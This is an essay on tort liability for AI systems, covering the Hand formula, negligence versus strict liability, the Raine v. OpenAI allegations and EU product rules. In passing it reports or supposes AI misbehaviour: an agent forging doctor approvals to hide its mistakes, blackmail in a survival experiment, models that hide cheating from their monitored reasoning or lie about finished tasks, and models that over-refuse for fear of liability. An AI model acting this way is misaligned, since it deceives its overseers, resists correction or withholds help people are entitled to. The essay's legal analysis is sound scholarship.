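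In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The man employed to look after her had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if:

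B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, it is more useful to compare the cost with the reduction in the expected loss:

cost < (chance without the precaution − chance with it) × loss

Suppose a developer tests its agents on a network connected to the internet. Each year there is a 3% chance that an agent will get into some outsider's computers without permission and cause a loss of $100 million. Isolating the network would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%:

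(3% − 0.5%) × $100 million = $2.5 million

Isolation costs less than the loss it prevents, so reasonable care requires it.

Now suppose the developer doesn't isolate the network, an agent breaks into one particular company, and that company sues. The developer's lawyer might argue that the chance of an intrusion into this company was only 0.03%, and that isolation would have cut it to 0.005%:

(0.03% − 0.005%) × $100 million = $25,000

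The first count is the right one, because the developer pays for isolation once and it protects every outsider at the same time. If there are 100 equally likely victims, each gets $25,000 worth of protection, which adds up to $2.5 million, more than the $2 million that isolation costs. If each victim could count only its own $25,000, the developer would never have to isolate the network, however many companies it endangered. The lawyer's argument is like describing an accident in so much detail that nobody could have foreseen it. The company that sues must still prove that the developer owed it a duty and that its own loss was not too remote, but those questions are separate from whether the developer was careless.

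The result also depends on what else the developer has done. Suppose a filter on outgoing traffic costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance from 3% to 1%. The filter prevents $2 million of expected loss, so the developer should install it. Isolating the network as well would then cost $2 million and prevent only another $500,000 of expected loss. Leaving the network connected would therefore be careless only if the developer had not installed the filter.

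Nobody knows real probabilities this precisely. Without the filter, isolation is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of an intrusion by at least two percentage points, and experts for the two sides could easily disagree about whether it does. The formula is more helpful when a precaution is cheap. If testing the hospital agent on invented waiting lists costs $20,000, and we value a life at $10 million, the test is worth running if it reduces the chance of one death by at least 0.2 percentage points.

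### Evidence of care

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They hear what other companies do, what the developer promised, what its tests showed and what the law required.

Industry custom is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges lost them in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios. Hand, who also wrote this decision, still held the tugs at fault, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This rule matters for the most advanced AI models because only a handful of companies make them, and those companies could set their own legal standard if custom were decisive.

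A developer's own safety framework shows which precautions it thought sensible and affordable. If the hospital agent's developer had promised to test every update on urgent patients and then skipped the test, the family's lawyers would tell the jury. But courts don't usually treat a broken internal rule as automatic proof of negligence, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards.

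Test results can help either side. A good score is evidence of care only if the test resembled the way people would use the system. If the developer tested the agent on lists of five patients and the hospital's lists had 200, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform there.

If a developer breaks a safety law meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened, many US courts treat the breach as negligence in itself. California presumes negligence but allows the defendant to offer an excuse. Obeying the law is evidence of care, but a careful developer may have to do more. Few such laws exist for AI so far. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, a category that would not include the death of one patient.

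### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many scholars would replace negligence with strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

He mainly argues that these models bring benefits that their developers can't charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, though it would earn little from the good that other students did with the same lessons. A developer liable for every overdose would also have a reason to make its model refuse ordinary questions about medicine doses. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if providing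 the information was unjustified.

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, would make up for such unpaid benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse the question about medicines, and that nobody is likely to design a subsidy for each useful answer. This point is strong for models that give information to the public, but it seems weaker for the hospital agent, because the developer can charge the hospital for much of the value of the scheduling.

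Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. In one of his examples, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage, but the developer has only $5 billion. The last column below adds the cost of each safety programme to the damages the developer can expect to pay under strict liability, which can't exceed $5 billion:

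| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under the Hand formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected damage. A strictly liable developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme.

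Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million for it and save $10 million compared with the basic programme. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would still do better financially by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So negligence can improve on strict liability in this example, but it may not produce the care that the Hand formula requires.

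Weil's other objection is that courts in negligence cases look for precautions the defendant failed to take, and may find none if nobody knows how to make a model safe. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that a jury is unlikely to draw Weil's distinction, because under California's standard instruction jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all said they took reasonable precautions.

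Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law leaves gaps. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law protects people from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. He would therefore have courts require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them. This could bring back the problem of the agent's intent. A salesman who repeats a false claim in good faith has not committed fraud, so a court would have to decide whether the agent was lying or mistaken. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could instead ask whether the agent's behaviour violated clear expectations of safety, which avoids this difficulty.

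He thinks no version of tort law removes a developer's incentive to avoid looking for dangers, since its own test results may become evidence against it. He concludes that governments also need to regulate frontier AI in advance, with independent experts checking that developers investigate the risks.

### Defective design

Someone injured by an AI system may also claim that it was a defective product. US courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. This is close to the Hand formula, except that the jury examines the product instead of the developer's conduct. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California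 allows a claimant to use either test. If the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The family in the hospital agent case would find it hard to propose different weights, because nobody could say with confidence which change in training would have removed the preference for short operations without causing another problem. They would do better to propose a change to the surrounding program, such as requiring a doctor's approval before any patient marked urgent moves down the list.

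*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major US case about whether these rules apply to chatbots based on foundation models. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to chatbots on the company's Character.AI app, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and, as Ramakrishnan reports, treated the chatbot as a product. It did so only for alleged defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not for the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a safer design had been available.

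Other courts may disagree that software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated a ride-hailing app as one, while a California trial court held that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims to go ahead. He is open to product liability for AI as an addition to negligence, but not a replacement for it. In US law, product liability generally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product, so it wouldn't cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, or one that causes harm while the developer is using it internally.

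### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which makes design claims under both strict product liability and negligence. The claims drawn from it below are allegations, not findings.

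As evidence of an alternative design, the lawyers point to restrictions that OpenAI had already placed on ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content from July 2022 until May 2024. ChatGPT also refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so the lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made it end dangerous conversations too.

These examples make it hard to claim that refusal was technically impossible, but they don't show that refusing was the better design. A person in distress might be worse off if the chatbot ended the conversation, and some people who ask about suicide are researchers or worried relatives. A court would have to compare refusal with what ChatGPT did and with intermediate designs, such as refusing to give information about methods while directing the user to help and alerting a human reviewer.

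The family doesn't have to prove what ChatGPT intended. They allege that it was working as OpenAI had designed it, and they want to establish the company's state of mind. They don't need to do so to prove negligence, but they do to win punitive damages. In California, a company may have to pay punitive damages if one of its officers, directors or managing agents consciously disregarded other people's safety. The lawyers therefore try to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, not just that it should have known.

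They rely first on changes to the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. In May 2024, five days before releasing the model GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. The old rule is good evidence that OpenAI knew the subject was dangerous, but the change is weaker evidence that it disregarded the danger, because it might have believed that a sympathetic conversation was safer than a refusal. Emails or minutes explaining the decision would help to settle whether it did.

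The lawyers also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so it could launch before Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If a jury believed this, it could find that he had knowingly taken a risk. It would still need evidence that the risk he knew about included harm to users in distress. Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it says required extensive outside evaluation of high-risk systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so it could reply that this requirement didn't apply.

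The test scores show most clearly how one document can support different claims. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. According to the complaint, a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 shows GPT-4o scoring 73.5% in longer conversations. The lower score suggests that a more realistic test would have revealed the problem, which supports the negligence claim. But the document came out four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew while he was alive. The 100% score may even help OpenAI on that point, since it gave the company reason to think the model was safe. In its answer to the lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health.

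A blog post that OpenAI published on the day the parents sued has the same limitation. The company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Edelson PC treats this as an admission that OpenAI had known about the flaw and hidden it, but acknowledges that the company may have discovered it in testing or in the months after launch. To prove conscious disregard, the family would need to show that OpenAI knew about the flaw before April 2025.

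Finally, the lawyers say that OpenAI's software recorded warning signs throughout Adam's conversations. Those records are strong evidence that the company could have intervened, but they don't prove that any employee knew about him, just as an entry in the hospital agent's log doesn't prove that a doctor read it.

### When nobody can explain the failure

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. This reasoning became the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). Traditionally, it lets a jury infer negligence if the accident is of a kind that doesn't usually happen without it, the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, and the injured person didn't contribute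 to it. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) similarly argues that courts can infer fault in AI cases without direct evidence.

The hospital agent's family could use this doctrine only if fatal mistakes of this kind usually result from carelessness. Suppose careful developers' agents schedule 900,000 patients and careless developers' agents schedule 100,000. The careful developers' agents fatally misrank one patient in 100,000, causing nine deaths, while the careless developers' agents fatally misrank 20 in 100,000, causing 20 deaths. The careless developers' agents then cause 20 of the 29 deaths, or 69%, so it is reasonable to infer carelessness from a death. But if they fatally misrank only three patients in 100,000, they cause three of 12 deaths, or 25%, and a death alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

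Who controlled the agent also matters, because if the hospital chose the agent's settings and supplied its data, the mistake might have been the hospital's fault rather than the developer's.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for what he calls behavioural malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The jury could infer from the chatbot's behaviour alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He thinks such behaviour is powerful evidence of negligence because the developer either failed to run a test that would have revealed the danger or knew about it and released the model anyway. He would not extend the rule to every error, because even a very careful developer may produce a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

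A claimant who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the harm. Weil argues that this will be hard with opaque models, because the family would have to show that more testing would have prevented the death. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement once the defendant's negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may find that the negligence caused it.

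On that reasoning, the jury could find causation without hearing from an expert on the model's internals if the developer was careless not to test how the agent ranked urgent patients, and one of them died because of how the agent ranked him. The expert's evidence might not be admissible anyway.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, whose text appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, stops defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell.

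The statute leaves the defendant's other arguments available. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. In the hospital case, the developer could still argue that:

- the patient would have died even if he had kept his place on the list (causation);
- no careful developer would have foreseen the error (foreseeability);
- the hospital was at fault because it switched off the approval step (the comparative fault of another person or entity).

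The agent is not a person or other entity that the law can hold at fault, so the developer presumably can't ask the jury to assign it part of the blame.

AB 316 doesn't presume that the developer was careless or require the developer to explain the system. It rules out the defence that the agent decided by itself, but a developer's lawyer can restate much of that argument as a claim that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision, which may be a defence. The statute should be most useful against a claim that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of responsibility between the developer and the death.

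### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive, does much more to help claimants who can't explain what went wrong. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

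A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. The claimant doesn't have to identify an alternative design, and a product isn't defective just because a better one is released later.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The hospital patient's family might ask for test results, earlier complaints and the records of the agent's decision. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form, which would help if the developer handed over a huge volume of logs.

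The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain circumstances:

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
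| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is designed for systems that nobody can explain, but its effect may vary between countries. In Germany, a civil claimant normally has to convince the judge that a fact is true, so having to show only that the fact is likely is a real advantage. In Ireland, a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

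A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is an objective test, so it doesn't matter whether the developer itself knew. Showing that nobody understands the model's internals should not be enough either. If testing the hospital agent on invented waiting lists could have revealed its dangerous preference, the defect was discoverable. A manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

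The rules on shared blame favour the patient more than California's do. If the agent was defective and the hospital had switched off the approval step, the developer would still owe the family full compensation, though it might recover some of it from the hospital under national law.

The directive lets people claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even partly. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so a business whose records an agent destroyed would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on fault.

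The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims of that kind. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage caused by AI systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a business in that position depends on whatever help national law provides.

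## The arguments for each standard

Under the European directive, the hospital patient's family could win even if no one found out what the agent was trying to do. Some disagree with this approach. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its products had penetrated an Australian government system. An Australian official said that responsibility for these incidents must be "traced back to the intent" of whoever made or directed the agent, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express.

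The official was talking about human intent. A court could also look for intent in the agent itself, but a good reason to examine people's intent may not apply to an agent's.

### Liberty and the chilling effect

Ayres and Balkin base their case for an objective standard mainly on liberty:

1. The best reasons for requiring proof of what someone was thinking are to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent or valuable conduct.
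2. Today's AI programs have no liberty to protect, and a lawsuit can't frighten them.
3. So courts should apply an objective standard to harm done through AI programs.

In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained how an objective test for threats would silence people who had threatened nobody. A speaker may stay silent because he does not know whether his words cross the line, fears that a court will get it wrong, or does not want to risk the legal costs, but a language model has none of these worries.

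People who read a model's output have rights, however, because the First Amendment also protects listeners. Ayres and Balkin reply that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court considers the speaker or the listener. A newspaper that knowingly lies about a politician gets no extra protection because its readers enjoy the story. This reply shows that listeners' rights don't add to speakers' rights, but an objective standard can still harm readers if fear of lawsuits keeps true stories out of the newspaper.

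A more serious objection is that the law might chill the behaviour of developers and users, since the program itself never pays damages. A developer may not know how much testing counts as reasonable, may fear that a jury will get it wrong, and has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability in particular would make models refuse to answer useful questions, but accepts that mistakes and legal costs can have a similar effect under negligence. He notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude contrasts frank advice with advice made overly cautious by fear of liability. He also thinks lawsuits have probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

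Ayres and Balkin's standard could affect users more directly. The First Amendment protects a blogger who honestly believes a false story about a senator, even if he was careless to believe it. If he got the story from a chatbot, their standard would apparently make him liable for publishing something he should have known was false. He has as much liberty as any other blogger, so their argument about programs can't justify giving him less protection.

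One possible reply is that companies are harder to deter from speaking. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chilling than most other speech. A company that sells shoes has a strong reason to keep advertising them. But a chatbot's answer isn't an advertisement, and its developer loses very little by having it refuse one question about medicine doses, because a subscriber usually pays the same fee either way.

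The threat of lawsuits can therefore deter useful speech, but this is a poor reason to investigate the model's intent. Requiring claimants to prove that the model meant harm would reduce lawsuits against the developer, but its protection would depend on something it couldn't reliably check before release. Requiring proof of what the developer knew would protect it more sensibly. The problem hardly arises with the hospital agent, because ordering a surgical list doesn't involve anyone's freedom of speech.

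### Control, opacity and practicality

Another argument for the objective standard is that liability is most useful when it falls on people who can reduce a risk. Developers and deployers choose an agent's training, tools and supervision, and decide whether to use an agent at all, while the agent has no money to lose. So courts should judge whether developers and deployers acted reasonably. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, put it more bluntly at a Washington event in October 2026: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, in *Panel*).

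Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that people don't lose control of a risk just because a system is hard to explain. On this view, people cause harm to other people through AI systems. Calling a system autonomous leads lawmakers to underestimate how much people could do to prevent harm, and leads courts to overlook the connection between a particular person's conduct and what the system did.

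It may still be unclear which people to hold responsible. One company may build a model, another may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. Kim considers this spread of causes the main difficulty in allocating liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, causing a patient to be misdiagnosed. He argues that the developer shouldn't have to pay unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Under the argument from control, a court should ask what each company could reasonably have done, but the argument doesn't establish how to divide responsibility among them.

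Another argument against requiring victims to prove a model's intent is that it would reward developers for keeping their models hard to interpret. Victims would lose whenever nobody could determine what the model intended. Developers partly control whether anyone can, because they choose whether to keep the model's reasoning visible, save its records and pay for research on its internals.

An objective standard can also reward developers for staying ignorant, since their own test results may become evidence against them. But a court applying that standard can treat the failure to run an obvious test as careless. A court that considered the model's intent could also reduce the problem, for instance by presuming a harmful aim if the developer had deleted the agent's logs. The argument is therefore a reason not to make victims prove intent without help, but it is not a reason to ignore evidence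 of intent when it exists.

The simplest argument for the objective standard is that courts can apply it now. Juries know how to compare a company's conduct with that of a careful company, whereas no method of finding an agent's aim has a known error rate for real accidents. Juries also misjudge reasonable care, especially when they know how badly things turned out, but a judge can limit this hindsight bias by focusing on what the developer knew at the time. Nobody has an equally practical way to correct a mistaken finding about a model's motives.

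### Blame and punishment

The main argument for a subjective standard is that blame and punishment should match culpability, which depends partly on what the wrongdoer knew and wanted. As Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, remarked in 1881, even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. On this view, a court should establish the wrongdoer's state of mind before it punishes anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Counterman*. It settled on recklessness partly because a reckless speaker consciously accepts a substantial risk of causing serious harm, which is worse than making a bad mistake.

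This is a good argument for investigating the minds of people a court might punish. It supports investigating the model's mind only if the court is going to punish the model, and it is hard to see how a court could do that. A developer can delete or retrain a dangerous model, but should do so whether or not the model deserves it.

If the court instead punishes the developer because its model was malicious, the punishment no longer matches the developer's culpability. If the hospital agent's developer took every reasonable precaution, the developer would be no more to blame if the agent had wanted the patient dead than if it had misread his notes. According to Keith, participants at the Washington event warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent did something unlawful.

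The case for compensation is different from the case for punishment. The patient's family have lost his income whatever anyone was thinking, and under a negligence standard they can recover it without showing that the developer deserves punishment.

A finding that the model was malicious could help the developer present itself as a fellow victim. In California, AB 316 stops developers from using a version of this argument as a defence in civil cases, but they could still make it to a prosecutor or the public.

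Such findings may also be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 serious incidents result from a harmful aim and the rest are accidents. Investigators correctly identify the aim in 80% of the intentional cases, but also find one in 10% of the accidents. They would identify 40 intentional cases and wrongly describe 95 accidents as intentional. Only 40 of the 135 findings, about 30%, would be correct, which is too few to justify sending anyone to prison on such a finding.

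### Different repairs for the same harm

The same evidence may be good enough to decide how to repair the agent. Suppose the hospital agent has marked several surgical lists as approved by a doctor, although no doctor had seen them. It may have confused a doctor's approval with an automatic check for typing errors. Or it may have learned that doctors don't look at lists marked as approved, and marked these lists to hide its mistakes. Clearer labels would probably fix the confusion but wouldn't stop the agent from hiding mistakes, so the hospital needs to find out, as well as it can, which explanation is correct.

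It may not need to be very sure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent is hiding its mistakes. Taking it offline for a month of checks would cost $200,000, while leaving a deceptive agent in use would cause $2 million of harm on average. Leaving this agent in use would then have an expected cost of:

30% × $2 million = $600,000

The hospital should take it offline, although the agent is probably just confused.

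The best objection is that a good safeguard may work whatever the agent's motive. If the hospital's software records an approval only when a doctor logs in, the agent can't forge one, and nobody has to work out why it tried. Such a safeguard is the better solution where it is available, but it is less useful if nobody can list all the ways an agent might hide a mistake. An agent that was only confused would probably stop once it could no longer mark the lists, while one that was hiding its mistakes might start deleting complaints.

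Wrongly inferring intent can also make things worse. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Engineers who wrongly concluded that an agent was dishonest, and trained it to stop sounding dishonest, might make it harder to monitor without making it safer.

Engineers make most decisions about repairs, but courts sometimes make them too. In autumn 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group, according to The Indian Express. A judge who grants such a request has to decide which measures would work, and may need to know whether the model was confused or concealing something in earlier incidents. The judge could consider evidence about the model's motives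 without finding the model guilty of anything.

### Predicting the next harm

People also investigate motives to find out whether something will happen again. A driver who hits a cyclist on purpose is a greater danger to other cyclists than one who skids on ice. Similarly, an agent that postpones cardiac patients in order to keep operating theatres full has a reason to do it again, while one that misread a single record does not. So evidence of intent should help to predict future harm.

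But confusion can be just as persistent. If the agent always reads "hold" as "postpone", it will make the same mistake at every hospital where doctors use the word. Investigators can also estimate how likely the harm is to recur without naming a motive, by counting how many urgent patients the agent postpones in tests.

Knowing the motive is most useful when the next situation is unlike the last one. If the agent wants full operating theatres, it might start booking operations that patients don't need, and a test that counts only postponed patients would miss this. If it only misunderstands "hold", there is no reason to expect unnecessary operations.

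Such predictions are risky because a model may not have the same aim in every context. In the blackmail experiment, for example, removing a single instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 much less likely to blackmail. Investigators who had inferred a general desire to survive from the original experiment would have expected a smaller change. A suspected motive is most useful as a guide to what to test next. If the agent doesn't book unnecessary operations when given the chance, either it doesn't want full theatres as much as investigators thought, or something else is stopping it.

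### The responsibility gap

An objective standard may leave some victims with nobody to hold responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2004:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The manufacturer and user of a machine that keeps learning can't predict or control everything it does.
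3. So we can't fairly hold them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. Our usual rules hold nobody else responsible for that harm.
5. So nobody is responsible for it.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias thinks we will keep using such machines because they can do things that simpler ones can't.

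The argument is flawed because predicting exactly what a machine will do is different from predicting what kinds of harm it might cause. The manufacturer may not have known that the robot dog would learn to gallop, but it could have foreseen that a robot moving around a flat might hit a child, and it could have limited the dog's speed.

Matthias acknowledges that a manufacturer can predict a machine's performance statistically, but argues that a statistic doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't settle who is responsible. Negligence law doesn't require a guarantee, though. A developer that knows how often its agent makes fatal mistakes can compare the cost of preventing them with the harm they would cause. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn people of a danger, and that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's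 fault. These concessions make the gap much smaller than it first appears.

In some of the remaining cases, nobody is to blame because nobody did anything wrong. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it much more likely to tell a healthy patient that she has cancer than to miss a cancer. They know that some healthy patients will be misdiagnosed, but they can't predict which ones. If that was the best available balance, and everyone understood the system's limits, it seems right not to blame the designers for each mistake.

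Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that negligence may be hard to prove if a model behaves harmfully in some way for the first time. It may also be difficult to show that the company intended harm, which some criminal charges require. Calo described the result as "the possibility of victims without perpetrators", according to The Indian Express.

Finding that the model intended the harm would identify a perpetrator, but it wouldn't compensate the victims. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested that Congress may need to clarify that AI agents are liable for harm to consumers in the way that individuals and companies are. People would then have to provide the agents with money or insurance. A court could instead make the developer pay for any harm its model intended, even if the developer had been careful. That is liability without fault, which lawmakers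 can adopt without requiring anyone to determine what the model intended. Leaving intent out would also avoid the odd result that a developer pays if its model was malicious but not if it was confused.

### If AI systems do have intentions

Ayres and Balkin claim only that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way that humans do. This is plausible if intentions require consciousness or a human kind of understanding, but much less so if an intention is a plan that guides later choices, or a pattern that lets people predict behaviour. An agent that keeps to a written goal has at least some of what we normally mean by an intention.

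Developers' own reports support the same conclusion. Ramakrishnan cites METR's May 2026 risk report, in which companies described models lying to users about finished tasks and practising "deliberate deception" to hide failures. He adds that researchers disagree about how to interpret experiments on deceptive models. The companies' descriptions may also reflect how people naturally talk about such behaviour more than any careful test of intent.

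Kim argues that the output of a machine-learning system comes down to data, algorithms, statistics and the conditions in which people run it. This is a useful warning against assuming that a system has a mind. But the argument can't show that the system has no intentions, since someone could also describe a surgeon's decision entirely in terms of brain cells.

Even if AI systems do have intentions, the argument from control would still largely hold. Employees have intentions, and courts still ask whether their employer chose and supervised them carefully. The practical arguments would also hold, because people may still be unable to tell what an AI system's intentions are.

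The argument from liberty would mostly hold even if AI systems had intentions. A cat stalking a bird plausibly intends to catch it, but nobody thinks the cat has a right to free speech. A subjective standard could protect an AI system's liberty only if the system also had an interest in being free. If some future system had such an interest, it would be unfair to punish it without considering what it had known and wanted, but that would not be a reason to let a careless developer avoid compensating the victims.

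Accepting that models have intentions could change some lawsuits, though. It would remove one obstacle to treating an agent like an employee whose wrongs the employer has to pay for. It might also let developers argue that a model's deliberate choice excuses their own carelessness, since courts sometimes excuse a careless person when someone else's deliberate wrongdoing was the more immediate cause of the harm.

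The argument that a developer isn't to blame because its model deceived people intentionally should usually fail, because courts generally don't excuse a defendant whose carelessness exposed people to that very wrongdoing. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't escape blame by pointing out that the burglar acted deliberately. A developer that fails to guard against deception by its model is in a similar position.

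### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if the rubble hits someone, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The same is true of someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses these examples to argue for similar liability for frontier AI. The victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model intended anything.

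Weil's argument starts with negative externalities, which are costs that people impose on others without paying for them. Weil points out that developers of frontier AI create risks for people who have no say in the matter. If developers had to pay for all the harm, they would have a reason to reduce the risk even when no court could identify the right precaution. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. State legislatures could also instruct courts to do so.

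Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Ramakrishnan thinks AI development often would not meet this definition. More companies are likely to build models with dangerous abilities, which would make the activity more common. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. A developer whose agents cause damage during its own training runs is closer to a company that uses dynamite itself.

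Even then, the rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity unusually dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened a mother mink on a farm, and she killed her kittens. The Supreme Court of Washington rejected the farmer's strict liability claim because that was not the kind of harm that makes blasting unusually dangerous. So a court would still have to decide how broadly to describe what an AI system had done. An agent that only stole data would probably fall outside the rule because it had done no physical harm.

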